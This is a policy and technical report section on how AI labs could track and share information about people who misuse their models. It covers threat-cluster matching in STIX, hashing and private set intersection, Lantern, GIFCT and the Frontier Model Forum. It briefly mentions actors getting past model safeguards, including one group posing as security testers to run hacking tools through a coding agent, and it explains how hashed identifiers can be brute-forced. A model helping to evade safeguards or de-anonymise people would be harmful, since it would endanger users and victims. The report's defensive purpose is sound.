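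The attribution also has to stay out of the cluster record. OASIS recommends a new ID whenever a change substantially alters an object's meaning, and gives the example of changing a threat actor's country. If a lab wrote "China" into a cluster and later decided on Russia, the cluster would arguably need a new ID, and older reports would point to the wrong record. If the lab instead linked the cluster to a separate actor record, it could withdraw that link and add another, and the cluster would keep its ID because the underlying activity had not changed.

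STIX can calculate the ID of a simple technical fact, such as a domain, from the fact itself, so two companies that record the same domain can independently get the same ID. This would be risky for email addresses, because anyone who guessed an address could calculate the ID and check for a match. Labs would need a safer way to compare accounts.

### Claims that two records match

The proposed format records each match as a claim that somebody made on a certain date and gives it one of five types, whereas an alias table typically presents a match as a fact.

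| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same as | Both records describe the same thing | Microsoft's Strontium and CrowdStrike's Fancy Bear |
| Part of | One record falls entirely within the other | Storm-2945 and Midnight Blizzard |
| Overlaps with | The records share some activity | APT29 and Nobelium, as Mandiant described them in 2022 |
| Uses the same tool | The only known connection is a tool | Axiom and the Winnti Group |
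| Different from | Someone checked and found no match | The two Operation Daybreaks |

A "different from" claim could have prevented the Operation Daybreak merger that Roa and colleagues found, because software can read such a claim more easily than a written note.

Each claim would also include its author, the period it covers and how the author knows. The proposal has three levels of evidence:

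- **Compared:** two organisations compared private evidence.
- **Checked:** one organisation checked its own data against published indicators.
- **Read:** the author relied only on public reports.

These levels are separate from confidence. An analyst can be very confident after reading five articles, but readers should still know that the analyst relied on articles.

Software could chain only "same as" claims: if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, it could treat A and C as the same. If A only overlaps with B, the software could show B to someone who searched for A, but it could not merge the two. "Part of" claims could logically be chained too, but vendors keep changing the boundaries of their groups, so it seems safer to leave that inference to a person.

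People who match entries in other kinds of database already use similar rules. In a draft of SKOS, its format for vocabularies, the web standards body W3C specified that if A is an exact match for B and B for C, then A is an exact match for C. It also added a weaker "close match", and ruled out calling one term both an exact match for another and broader than it, so software can catch the contradiction. Mapping Commons' guide *How to pick the right mapping predicates* gives the example of a program that may merge entries only when they match exactly.

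Mapping Commons advises against using "close" because the word, taken literally, describes most matches. MISP's links have the same problem. Dulaunoy's earlier draft of *MISP galaxy format* (2019) includes an example link with the type "similar" and the tag "very-likely". A reader can't tell whether the two entries are very likely the same group or just very likely to resemble each other.

Even "same as" claims become less reliable when chained. For example, if each claim has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a chain of three has a 73% chance of being right. Software should therefore show the claims behind each merger and the weakest evidence among them.

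STIX can store most of this. Each link has a creation date and can also have an author, start and end dates, and a confidence score from 0 to 100. Its type can be any short label, so labs could add "part-of" or "overlaps-with" without waiting for a new version of STIX. The predefined types are less helpful. "Related-to" is deliberately vague, and OASIS doesn't specify which record in a "duplicate-of" link is the duplicate or what the recipient should do about it.

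STIX also handles copied claims well. An organisation that republishes an object unchanged must keep the original ID and author, so a program would count a match from Microsoft as one claim no matter how many tables copied it. An organisation that edits the claim must give it a new ID and would need an extra field to credit the original, because STIX doesn't allow one link to point to another.

Anyone who disagrees with someone else's link can attach an "opinion" object to it. In an example from OASIS, an analyst strongly disagrees with a link because it seems too great a change of target for PandaCat, an invented group that has spent three years attacking Spanish infrastructure. MITRE could use an opinion object to record its doubts about Microsoft's match between Deep Panda and APT19.

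### An example with two labs and a vendor

This example extends the pump case, and its details are invented. The vendor tracks the intruders as group V. Lab A has banned an account that drafted the emails sent to the pump maker, the shipyard and the university. With the vendor's help, lab A compares the drafts with the emails that arrived. All three match, down to an unusual spelling mistake, and lab A finds no other activity on the account. It claims that its cluster, A, is the same as V.

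Lab B has banned five accounts that paid with the same stolen card. Two of them debugged the small program, and the code matches the vendor's published analysis. The other three wrote fake invoices to hospitals, which the vendor has never seen group V do. Lab B claims only that its cluster, B, overlaps with V.

| Records | Author | Date | Type | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and V | Lab A | 3 March | Same as | Compared |
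| B and V | Lab B | 20 March | Overlaps with | Checked |

An ordinary alias table would put A, B and V in one row, which implies that A matches V, B matches V, and A matches B. Only the first match has been claimed. The vendor's customers would read that V sends fake invoices to hospitals. If the vendor had attributed V to a government, the table would also imply that the people behind the invoices are government hackers, although they may be ordinary criminals who bought the same stolen card.

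Under the proposed rules, software could merge A with V but would have to keep B separate. Someone who searched for A would see that B overlaps with the same group. This would give the two labs a good reason to talk, since B's two programming accounts may belong to the person lab A banned.

If lab B searched its data for group V and found nothing, it could report that too. STIX has a "sighting" object, which records the belief that someone has seen a particular threat, and its count can be zero. Publishing a zero would save other labs from asking, although it would only mean that lab B found nothing with the indicators it had.

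### Merges, splits and withdrawals

In May, lab B learns that a criminal forum sold the stolen card's details to dozens of buyers. The card no longer connects the five accounts, so lab B splits its cluster into B1, the two programming accounts, and B2, the three invoice accounts. It retires the number B and links it to both new records. Neither record reuses B, because readers of earlier reports would take it to mean all five accounts.

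The claim that B overlaps with V does not automatically apply to B1 or B2. Lab B has to review it first. After a comparison with the vendor, Lab B claims that B1 is the same as V. Software can now treat A, V and B1 as one group, but it should mark the match between A and B1 as inferred because the two labs never compared their records. B2 has no link to any of them.

Merging is easier when the same lab has accidentally opened two records for one cluster. The lab keeps one number and redirects the other to it. ATT&CK does this with what MITRE's *Relationship Types* calls a "revoked-by" link, which connects a withdrawn object to its replacement.

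Matches between different organisations shouldn't lead to this kind of merger, which is hard to reverse. In STIX, only an object's creator can withdraw it, and the withdrawal is permanent. If Mandiant had withdrawn the number for UNC2452 when it merged the cluster into APT29, and later changed its mind, it would have had to issue a new number. With a "part of" claim, both numbers would have stayed in use and Mandiant could have withdrawn the claim.

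Some records will turn out to be mistakes with no replacement. MITRE's *ATT&CK Changes Between v15.1 and v16.0* distinguishes between revoked objects, which have a replacement, deprecated objects, which don't, and deleted objects, which are removed from the data. A shared format should avoid deletion, because old reports that cite a deleted record would point to nothing. If a lab had to erase a record, for instance because it had wrongly accused someone, it could keep only the number, the date and a note that the record was withdrawn.

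Permanent numbers would also help corrections spread. If people kept a claim's number when they copied it, their software could check for a newer version and find out if the claim had been withdrawn. In an example from OASIS, a recipient gets an object's withdrawal before an older version of the object, and correctly ignores the older version. OASIS does not specify what software should do with withdrawn data, so labs would have to agree on that.

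### What AI misuse adds

STIX was designed for hacking, and a lab's records would need some extra fields. The following set is also a proposal.

| Field | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Model | Name and version, or unknown |
| Access route | Chat, coding tool, API, stolen key, reseller, user's own machine |
| Safeguard response | Refused, partly answered, answered, account banned, each with a date |
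| Autonomy | Gave advice, produced material, carried out approved steps, chose its own steps |
| Outside confirmation | None, partial, confirmed by a victim or investigator |

These fields belong in observation or account records, because one actor may use several models in different ways. Users can also be wrong about which model they are using. The person who thought Kimi was analysing surveillance footage was using Claude, so the record should show both the service the user chose and the model that produced the response.

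The access route probably reveals little about how dangerous someone is. Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the actors in their study had misused Claude Code, and risk scores were statistically indistinguishable between people who used only chat, only the API or only coding tools. The field still helps with matching, because an investigator who knows that someone used a stolen key will disregard the payment details.

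Each safeguard response needs a date because the response can change during a case, as it did for the user who planned a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. A refusal can be a reason to ask other labs, since some users, like the biology platform, take refused requests to another model.

The record needs a field for autonomy because Guru and colleagues found no ATT&CK number for it. In their account, the GTG-1002 group connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools on a computer running Kali Linux, an operating system made for that work, so that the model could run the tools itself. The four values in the table are rough, and investigators would sometimes disagree about which one applies, but the values would at least distinguish GTG-1002 from someone who asked for a phishing email.

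The record format includes a field for outside confirmation because labs mostly see what users and models write. Without that field, a database could list a scammer's boast about stealing money as a confirmed loss.

The STIX field "sophistication" may need a new definition. It describes the skill that an actor "must have to perform the attack". If a model supplies much of that skill, the difficulty of the attack is weaker evidence of the person's ability. Labs could record the person's apparent skill and the model's contribution separately.

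Guru and colleagues already score such parts separately before adding them up. They don't multiply the scores because the result would be zero whenever one part was missing, as it might be if an inexperienced user accidentally created a working computer worm with no intent to harm anyone. A shared record should keep the separate scores, since another lab can't recover them from the total.

To record techniques, labs could use the IDs in ATT&CK and in ATLAS, MITRE's companion catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In ATLAS, prompt injection is AML.T0051 and jailbreaking is AML.T0054. A record of GTG-1002 would need ATLAS for getting past Claude's safeguards and ATT&CK for breaking into the victims' networks. Neither catalogue is much help with political tweets or fake dating profiles, which don't involve an attack on a computer system.

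Labs could add the extra fields as STIX extensions instead of creating a new standard, and OASIS has a procedure for bringing approved extensions into STIX. The incident object would need the most work. In version 2.1 it is a stub with little more than a name and a description, and OASIS suggests using it as a base for extensions. An extension could take its fields from the OECD's framework and add links to clusters and accounts.

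### Objections to the design

Filling in six kinds of record and five kinds of claim is a lot of work for a busy investigator. People who tried to share incident reports had this problem with STIX. *TAXII Collection Template Definitions* (2026), a post on the forum of OASIS's threat intelligence committee, describes the large number of linked objects required as a major hurdle. It suggests a template specifying what each contributor should supply, which a server could enforce.

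Matching takes time too. Mapping Commons estimates that a quick review of a proposed match takes 10 to 100 seconds and a careful one 10 to 30 minutes. If a hypothetical lab had 40 clusters and ten candidate groups for each, careful reviews of all 400 pairs would take 67 to 200 hours. Using quick reviews to narrow these to one candidate per cluster, then carefully reviewing the remaining 40 pairs, would take about 8 to 31 hours in total. These estimates are for terms with definitions that anyone can look up. Matching threat clusters may take longer, as Mandiant took roughly 17 months to merge UNC2452 into APT29.

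The burden would be tolerable only if most fields were optional. A minimal record could have a number, a type, an author, a date and one sentence of description. Labs could add claims when they had reason to suspect a match, and many clusters would never need a claim.

False precision is harder to avoid. MISP scores confidence in an attribution from 0 to 100, where 50 means "no information" and lower scores mean the attribution is probably wrong. In Dulaunoy's draft, the example entry for Anchor Panda describes the group as "PLA Navy" and gives its country as China, but has a score of 50. Taken literally, that score means nothing is known about whether the attribution is right, so someone probably left a default value in place.

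STIX uses the same range, but a missing score there means the confidence is unspecified. A program that copied MISP's 50 into STIX would turn "no information" into what looks like moderate confidence. The proposal therefore uses three described levels of evidence instead of a score. Investigators could still choose the wrong level, but it would be much easier for another person to check whether two organisations had compared private evidence than whether a 70 should have been a 60.

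The most serious objection concerns people who don't belong to any organised group. If a man uses a chatbot to write threatening messages to a former partner, the lab needs a record of the account and perhaps of the incident. An actor record, which is a tool for tracking spies, would be badly out of proportion because it would be a permanent file on a private person, and links to other labs' records could reveal the victim as well as the stalker.

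Actor records should therefore be optional, and labs should not create them by default for private individuals. The biology cases are another reason for restraint, because OASIS defines threat actors as people or groups believed to have malicious intent, and Anthropic did not assert that about those researchers. An account or cluster record would let Anthropic describe their work without making that accusation.

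Fraud falls in between. Some scams have an organisation behind them, like the dating apps, and a campaign record would suit those well. But thousands of unrelated scammers may use the same script, and linking every pair of accounts with a "uses the same tool" claim would produce 499,500 useless links for just 1,000 accounts. It would be better to give the script its own record and link each account to that, which would take 1,000 links.

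A better format also wouldn't make anyone use it. STIX already allowed typed, dated links with named authors in June 2021. Four years later, Microsoft and CrowdStrike published an alias table with no column for the type of match, though they could have added one without a new standard.

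## Matching accounts across labs without handing over user data

In the pump case, the records of lab A and lab B ended up in one group only because each lab had compared its accounts with the vendor's evidence. Nobody broke into a network in the Kenyan tweets case, so there was no vendor to ask. To match such cases, labs have to compare accounts directly. A lab that sends another lab a list of suspects' email addresses gives away user data, including that of people it wrongly suspected, but if the labs share nothing, they won't find the match.

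### What the labs could compare

Two labs that may have banned the same person could compare at least six kinds of clue. The table gives rough judgements, not measurements.

| Clue | What it takes to change | Who else might share it |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | A few minutes | The owner, if someone hijacked the address |
| Phone number | A new SIM card or a rented number | The next person to get the number |
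| Payment card | Another card, perhaps a stolen one | The cardholder and anyone else who bought the details |
| Network address | A click in a VPN | Everyone on the same VPN, office or mobile network |
| Malware | Some rewriting, which AI now speeds up | Anyone who uses the same tool |
| Habits of working | Sustained attention | People who follow the same script |

The first four are the easiest for software to compare, but they are also the easiest for an actor to change. In the pump case, no method of comparing email addresses would have connected the intruder's accounts, because each lab had a different address.

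Many actors are less careful. One person registered a ChatGPT account with an email address also used for phishing. In a child abuse case from Brazil, Meta shared a suspect's usernames on the chat service Discord and some web addresses. The gaming company Roblox used them to find more accounts linked to a user it had already banned. This case comes from the *Lantern transparency report 2025* by the Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies that work against online child sexual abuse.

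Malware is harder to replace than an email address, but it can point to the wrong people, as Winnti did.

Habits may last longest because people don't notice their own. A lab can also describe a habit without naming anyone. For example, it could tell other labs to look for political tweets about Kenya in batches of exactly 50. But somebody has to judge whether two habits are similar enough to count as a match.

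### Sending the list openly

The simplest method is for lab A to send lab B a list of clues from its banned accounts. Lab B searches its own records, and its investigators review the results and tell lab A what they found. The investigators can also spot near matches, such as two email addresses that differ by one digit.

Lab A could send lab B a list of identifiers from accounts it suspects. This works well for domains used only for an attack, since they reveal little about any customer. It works much less well for email addresses and phone numbers, because lab B would learn that lab A suspects everyone on the list, including people who have never used lab B's service. Privacy law may also discourage the exchange.

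### Sending hashes

Labs could instead send hashes of the clues, much as vendors publish hashes of malware files. They would first agree on a format, because a capital letter or an extra space changes the hash. Lab A would then hash the phone numbers from its banned accounts and send only the hashes. Lab B would hash its own customers' numbers in the same way and look for matches.

The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, gives the example of hashing the fictional phone number 123-456-7890, which produces a random-looking string of 32 letters and digits. Although nobody can reverse the calculation, anyone can find the original number by hashing every possible phone number and checking which one produces the same string.

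A ten-digit phone number has at most ten billion possible values, and one modern graphics card could hash them all in less than two seconds with SHA-256, a common hashing method. According to *MAC Address Anonymization for Crowd Counting* (2020), a million cards of a model then on sale could compute about 5,700 trillion SHA-256 hashes a second, or 5.7 billion per card.

An attacker could also skip unused numbers. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025) describes how to enumerate three billion WhatsApp accounts, which people register with their phone numbers.

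Hashes of other identifiers can also be reversed by trying every possible value. There are about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses. A typical payment card has 16 digits, but the first six identify the issuer and the last is a check digit, which leaves a billion possibilities for each issuer code. Names are even easier to recover. *Options for encoding names for data linking* (2018), a study of how Australia's statistics bureau could match records, counts fewer than 400,000 surnames in use in the country and describes recovering a volunteer's name from a hash by trying the names in a directory.

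A recipient can identify a hashed email address by hashing the addresses it already has and looking for a match, even though email addresses have no fixed length and nobody can try them all. The FTC brought a case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service, for sharing customers' hashed email addresses with Facebook. It alleged that BetterHelp knew Facebook would match them to Facebook users, and that Facebook learned who was seeking counselling.

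One remedy is to add a long secret value, called a pepper, to each item before hashing it. An outsider would then have to guess the pepper too. *MAC Address Anonymization for Crowd Counting* estimates that a million graphics cards would need more than 10<sup>53</sup> years to try every possible 256-bit pepper. But two labs must use the same pepper to get matching hashes, so it protects the list from thieves but not from the other lab, which can guess phone numbers as quickly as before.

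Another approach is to send only the first few characters of a hash. *Practical Hash-based Anonymity for MAC Addresses* (2020) describes a service that lets people check for leaked passwords this way. The service returns every entry in its list that starts with those characters, and the user's own computer looks for an exact match, so the service can't tell which entry the user wanted. The method suits leaked passwords, but a lab that answered such queries would be disclosing hashes of its banned users' details, a few at a time.

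### Private set intersection

Private set intersection methods let two parties find the items on both their lists without showing each other the rest. One common version relies on the fact that raising a number to one power and then another gives the same result in either order.

Suppose both labs have the same email address on their lists, and an agreed public rule turns it into the number 3. Lab A chooses 5 as its secret power and lab B chooses 7. After each step, they divide by 23 and keep only the remainder.

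1. Lab A raises 3 to the power of 5, which gives 243, or a remainder of 13. It sends 13 to lab B.
2. Lab B raises 13 to the power of 7, which leaves a remainder of 9. It sends 9 back.
3. Lab B raises the 3 on its own list to the power of 7, which gives 2,187, or a remainder of 2. It sends 2 to lab A.
4. Lab A raises 2 to the power of 5, which gives 32, or a remainder of 9.

Both routes end at 9, so lab A knows that the address is on both lists. With full lists, lab B returns lab A's entries in their original order, so that lab A can tell which ones matched, but lab B shuffles its own entries before sending them. Real systems use much larger numbers, which make it impractical to work out the secret powers and very unlikely that two different addresses will end at the same value.

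Lab B can no longer guess phone numbers and check them against the values it received, because it would need lab A's secret exponent to do so. Lab A learns which entries match and roughly how long lab B's list is. Lab B learns the length of lab A's list, and lab A can then tell lab B which entries matched.

The method still has a serious loophole. If lab A put all ten billion phone numbers on its list, the matches would be lab B's entire list. The labs would need to limit the number of entries and let an auditor check that each entry came from a real case. They would also have to trust each other to some extent, since a lab could slip in a journalist's phone number to find out whether another lab had banned her.

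The basic method also finds only exact matches, so it is not much use for matching habits or rewritten malware. Vendors would probably gain less from it than labs would, because much of the private telemetry behind their clusters, such as the pattern of an intruder's logins, can't be reduced to a list of items.

Which lists the labs compare matters as much as the mathematics. Two labs could compare only their banned accounts, which would help them connect cases they already have. Or one lab could compare the other's banned accounts with all of its own customers. This could find actors it had missed, but would put many more innocent people at risk of a wrong match.

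### Lantern: sharing accounts

The closest precedent for sharing account details is Lantern, which the Tech Coalition launched in 2023. A company that finds child sexual exploitation on its service can upload a "signal", such as a web address, a hash or an account detail. Other members use it to check for related activity on their own services.

Lantern had 31 member companies at the end of 2025, including three financial institutions. They shared 983,602 signals that year, of which only 6,941 (0.7%) were account information. Nearly all the rest were web addresses and hashes. But for grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse them, the evidence was mainly behaviour, and 2,283 of the 2,375 signals were account information. Signals about AI misuse would probably look more like those for grooming, because labs want to find a person and often have no known image to search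 for.

Members reported acting against about 31,500 accounts in 2025 because of Lantern signals, in addition to those the original company had dealt with. The figure for 2024 was 102,082, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* (2025). The drop doesn't necessarily mean that Lantern became less useful, because reporting is voluntary and the Tech Coalition attributes changes between years partly to how companies handle signals and track results. It also acknowledges that account signals have declined and that some signals arrive after a company has dealt with the activity.

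Lantern's members can see the signals themselves, which can include a person's name, date of birth, gender and contact details, according to BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program*. The Tech Coalition hired BSR, a consultancy, to examine the programme before its launch. Lantern protects the data by vetting members, binding them to a legal agreement and restricting access to the database.

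BSR supported Lantern's aim but found several ways it could harm innocent people. A company might upload a mistaken signal, and although most members checked signals by hand, others might act on it automatically. Several companies could then ban the same person, who might never learn that the bans were based on an alleged incident on another service. BSR also warned that signals lose context as they move between companies, which makes mistakes more likely.

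The Tech Coalition now requires a manual review before a company uploads a signal, and another before a recipient acts on it. Lantern does not support automated enforcement. When a signal is about an offender who is a child, the Tech Coalition can limit it to the company directly concerned. Labs could use the same restriction for any sensitive case. The 2025 report still gives no figure for wrongful bans or successful appeals, so outsiders can't tell how well these rules work.

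AI companies have so far had a small part in this. All 5,641 AI-related signals in 2025 were web addresses from social media companies, most commonly links to apps that create fake nude images. The Tech Coalition planned a group in 2026 for members that offer AI services. OpenAI is one of 11 companies that agreed to a similar scheme for sharing signals about scams, as The Next Web's *Google, Meta, Amazon and 8 other tech giants sign global accord* reports.

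### GIFCT: sharing content

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit organisation with 39 member platforms, runs a database of hashes of terrorist images, videos and documents. A member that finds such a video hashes it, labels it and adds the hash to the database. If somebody uploads the video to another member's service, that company's software can spot the match and send it to a person for review. The company then applies its own rules.

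Hashing protects images and videos much better than it protects phone numbers, because nobody can hash every possible video to find a match. GIFCT's database also contains no user data. GIFCT explains that it holds cryptographic hashes, which find only exact copies, and perceptual hashes, which find images or videos that look alike. Labs could use perceptual hashes for generated pictures, but these may not work for phishing emails, because two emails with the same purpose may have hardly a sentence in common.

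At the end of 2025, the database held about 2.4 million hashes of roughly 408,000 distinct items, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). That is about six hashes per item, presumably in part because people keep posting altered copies. Anthropic joined GIFCT that year, but GIFCT did not list it among the members using the database or connecting to it. X, one of GIFCT's four founders, left the same year.

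Members can record whether they agree with a hash's label, but only about 2% of hashes in the database had any such feedback. GIFCT (2025) reported the same figure a year earlier. Most of the feedback was positive, which is mildly reassuring, but the hashes members commented on may not be representative.

The digital rights group EFF objects that one company's mistake "echoes across social media platforms" and can remove evidence of war crimes or human rights violations that exists nowhere else. GIFCT can fairly reply that adding a hash doesn't remove anything from another member's service. Whether the mistake spreads still depends on how carefully each company reviews its matches, which outsiders can't easily check. In an open letter published by APC, an internet rights network, a group of organisations complained of a "persistent lack of transparency".

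The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) summarises a discussion of both programmes. Participants worried that the move from hashes of content to usernames and other personal signals made it easier to misidentify people. They also warned that such systems often run with little human review, and that small companies have the least capacity to check matches. One participant still thought the risks to human rights would probably be greater if companies didn't use these tools at all. That argument is strong when the tools target child abuse or terrorism, but weaker for much of what labs ban people for, such as fake political tweets.

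### Why most flags could be wrong

Suppose lab B has 100 million innocent customers and compares all its accounts with the ones lab A has banned. Its matching rule flags only one in every 100,000 innocent accounts. It also flags 400 accounts that do belong to people lab A banned. These numbers are invented.

| | Accounts flagged |
|---|---|
| Innocent: 100,000,000 ÷ 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Real matches | 400 |
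| Total | 1,400 |

Only 400 of the 1,400 flags (29%) are correct. Although the rule wrongly flags just one innocent customer in 100,000, most of the people it flags are innocent, because innocent customers far outnumber misuse actors. Private set intersection keeps the lists private, but a stolen card or a shared network address still matches the wrong person.

Requiring a second clue to match greatly reduces false matches if that clue is independent of the first. If the second clue matched 300 of the 400 real accounts and one in 100 of the wrongly flagged ones, lab B would have 310 flags, 97% of them correct, but would lose 100 real matches. Clues often aren't independent, though. Two strangers who buy stolen cards from the same forum may well use the same VPN because the forum recommends it.

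Comparing only banned accounts would reduce false matches. At the same error rate, a list of 20,000 banned accounts would produce a false match only about once in every five comparisons. The real rate would probably be higher, since banned users are more likely than ordinary customers to share stolen cards, resellers and VPNs. A false match would also do less immediate harm, because both labs would already have banned the accounts for their own reasons, but it could still put a petty scammer in the same cluster as a government's hackers.

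### A match as a lead

Because 71% of the flags are wrong, lab B can justify reviewing an account because of a match, but not banning it. An investigator should check what each person did on lab B's own service, and leave the account alone if there is no sign of misuse. Lantern already has this rule. At half an hour per account, reviewing all 1,400 flags would take 700 hours, so a lab with few investigators would do better to require a second clue before reviewing an account, or to compare only banned accounts.

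The reviewer should be especially careful with victims, such as the owner of a stolen API key. If a lab shared the owner's payment details without saying that the key was stolen, every other lab could end up investigating the owner.

A ban that follows from a match shouldn't count as new evidence. If lab B bans someone mainly because of lab A's signal and then uploads its own signal, lab C will see two labs that seem to agree, although only lab A had evidence of its own. Alias tables have the same problem when they copy each other's matches. Each signal should include the ID number of any earlier signal that prompted it, and lab B should upload its own only if it found misuse independently.

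Signals also need an expiry date, because phone numbers and network addresses get reassigned to new users. A lab might start with a week for a network address, three months for a payment card and a year for an email address, then adjust these periods as it learns how often old signals lead to real matches. BSR recommended time limits for personal data in Lantern, which now has a retention policy. Members removed 44,210 signals in 2025, including 453 pieces of account information.

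Waiting for a signal to expire takes too long for someone a lab has wrongly accused. BSR warned that users might get no explanation, no proper appeal and no prompt deletion of the mistaken signal. In Lantern, only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it. If labs adopted that rule, a person who won an appeal at lab B could still have a signal against them from lab A. Lab B should have to send its finding to lab A, which should have to review the signal and tell every lab that received it about any correction.

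Appeals are difficult because a full explanation can show real misuse actors how to avoid detection. If lab B tells one that their phone number led to the ban, they will use a different number next time. Lab B could instead tell the user that information from another company contributed to the decision, and let a reviewer who wasn't involved in the ban see the details. An innocent user would still have to argue against evidence they can't see, so the reviewer should ask lab A to confirm the signal before upholding the ban.

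## Who shares with whom today, and what makes labs share or hold back

Lab A and lab B in the pump case can compare their banned accounts only if both agree to, and each takes a risk by agreeing. If lab A's list leaks, the people on it find out that the lab has noticed them. If lab B never sends anything back, lab A has only helped a competitor. AI labs do share some information despite these risks, but their main agreement deals mostly with attacks on the models themselves and may not cover someone like the person who wrote the Kenyan tweets.

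### The Frontier Model Forum

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023. It began with informal briefings. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, for example, and when OpenAI published its reports on misuse, the Forum alerted researchers at other companies. In March 2025 all of its members signed an agreement to share information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

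- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in the material a model learns from)
- threats, such as threat actors, their methods and indicators of their activity
- "capabilities of concern", which are things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make a biological weapon

Sharing is voluntary and only members take part. In May 2026 the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Someone banned by all six could still use a model from xAI or a Chinese lab, or run one on their own computer.

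The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published in 2026, reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They also used the agreement to write guidance on dual-use prompts, which could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum plans a pilot with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier AI developers.

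The Forum calls the first year's results "promising" and credits the sharing with concrete improvements at member companies. But neither the update nor the Forum's later brief gives the number of reports shared or accounts banned as a result, so outsiders can't tell how much members share. Lantern and GIFCT do publish figures of this kind, though imperfect ones.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes sharing, reporting and response, which people often confuse. Sharing is voluntary and continuous, and information flows in several directions. Reporting usually means telling an authority about a particular event because a law requires it. Response means containing the damage. In the pump case, lab A would be sharing if it told lab B about the intruder, reporting if it notified a government, and responding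 when it banned the account.

The brief warns against requiring companies to report whatever they discuss in a sharing group, because they would then say less. That is plausible, but the Forum's members would have to do the reporting, so they have an interest in opposing such rules.

Members may use shared information for nine purposes, all limited to safety and security. One is threat detection, which includes "threat actor profiling", so a lab that legitimately received a report about a misuse actor could use it to look for the same person. It is less clear which misuse actors a member may report.

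### Whether "threats" include ordinary misuse

The Forum defines threats as those "directed to the unauthorized access or manipulation of frontier AI models", so the model is the target. Most misuse actors use the model as a tool against other targets, such as voters or people on dating apps.

The table applies the published definition to cases from the labs' reports. The Forum's members may read it differently.

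| Case | Does the definition of threats fit? |
|---|---|
| GTG-50020, who used stolen keys | Yes, because the access was unauthorised |
| GTG-1002, who posed as security testers | Yes, because they manipulated the model |
| Alibaba's use of fraudulent accounts | Probably, because it got access by deception |
| The platform that sent biology prompts to the most permissive model | Possibly, and the agreement is meant to deal with biological risks |
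| The scammers who recorded "kill" values | Doubtful, unless breaking the lab's rules is enough |
| GTG-54004, who wrote the Kenyan tweets | Doubtful, for the same reason |

The Forum describes the sharing as "narrowly scoped" and aimed at key risks to national security and public safety, including advanced hacking and weapons of mass destruction. A lab could argue that any use that breaks its terms of service is "unauthorised", which would cover the scammers, the tweets and nearly everyone else it bans. Even under that reading, fake dating profiles probably wouldn't fit the Forum's description.

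OpenAI nevertheless told Anthropic about the person behind the Kenyan tweets. That tip may have gone directly from one lab's investigators to the other's. Direct tips are quick and need no agreed definition. But someone at one lab has to guess which other lab the actor uses, and a third lab with the same user learns nothing.

The Forum could remove the doubt by adding a fourth category for people who use a model to harm others, whatever the method. Members might resist because fraud and propaganda would bring far more cases than attacks on models do. They could begin with cases where a lab has good reason to think the actor is using another member's model.

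### Sharing about copied models

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three labs had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors in violation of the labs' terms of service. This would help in a case like Zhipu's, where each lab had records of only part of the alleged operation.

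Labs also have an unusually strong reason to cooperate against distillation, because they are its victims. A warning from a competitor helps a lab spot a copying operation early and protect the product it sells. A lab loses much less money when someone uses its model to write political tweets. Cooperation on distillation therefore shows that rival labs can share information about users, but it is weak evidence that they would do the same for misuse that mainly hurts other people.

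If labs can find a lawful way to discuss a Chinese competitor's accounts, legal obstacles alone probably don't explain why they would stay silent about a gang of scammers.

### The proposed American centre

American companies in several industries exchange warnings about attacks through information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an ISAC for AI. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director was to set it up with the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

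In February 2026 the plan was still an "ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Nick Andersen, a senior official at the cybersecurity agency CISA, knew of no completion date. There is no sign that the centre has opened since.

In July, the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share software vulnerabilities that AI had found, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). That would help a power company fix its software, but the group's announced purpose does not include tracking the people who misuse models.

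President Trump's AI task force has set up subcommittees on working with infrastructure operators, on incident reporting and response, and on law enforcement. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that on 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. The members also discussed standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. They adopted no rules and created no new protections.

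CISA has been missing from the public discussion of the task force. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts worry the task force could struggle to deal with infrastructure operators without CISA.

### The 2015 sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share indicators of a cyber threat with each other or with the federal government. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that they are protected from lawsuits, including antitrust suits. This makes it the most relevant American law for labs that want to share information about hackers with each other.

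It is also close to expiring. The original law expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since alternated between short renewals and lapses. A stopgap funding bill moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

On 1 November, 35 business groups asked Congress to add a ten-year extension of the information sharing law to the annual defence bill. The House version of the bill includes one and the Senate version does not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant committee, wants any long extension to come with limits on government pressure over online speech. He objects to the past conduct of the agency CISA, which has the same initials as the law, and Senator Gary Peters has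 accused him of confusing the two.

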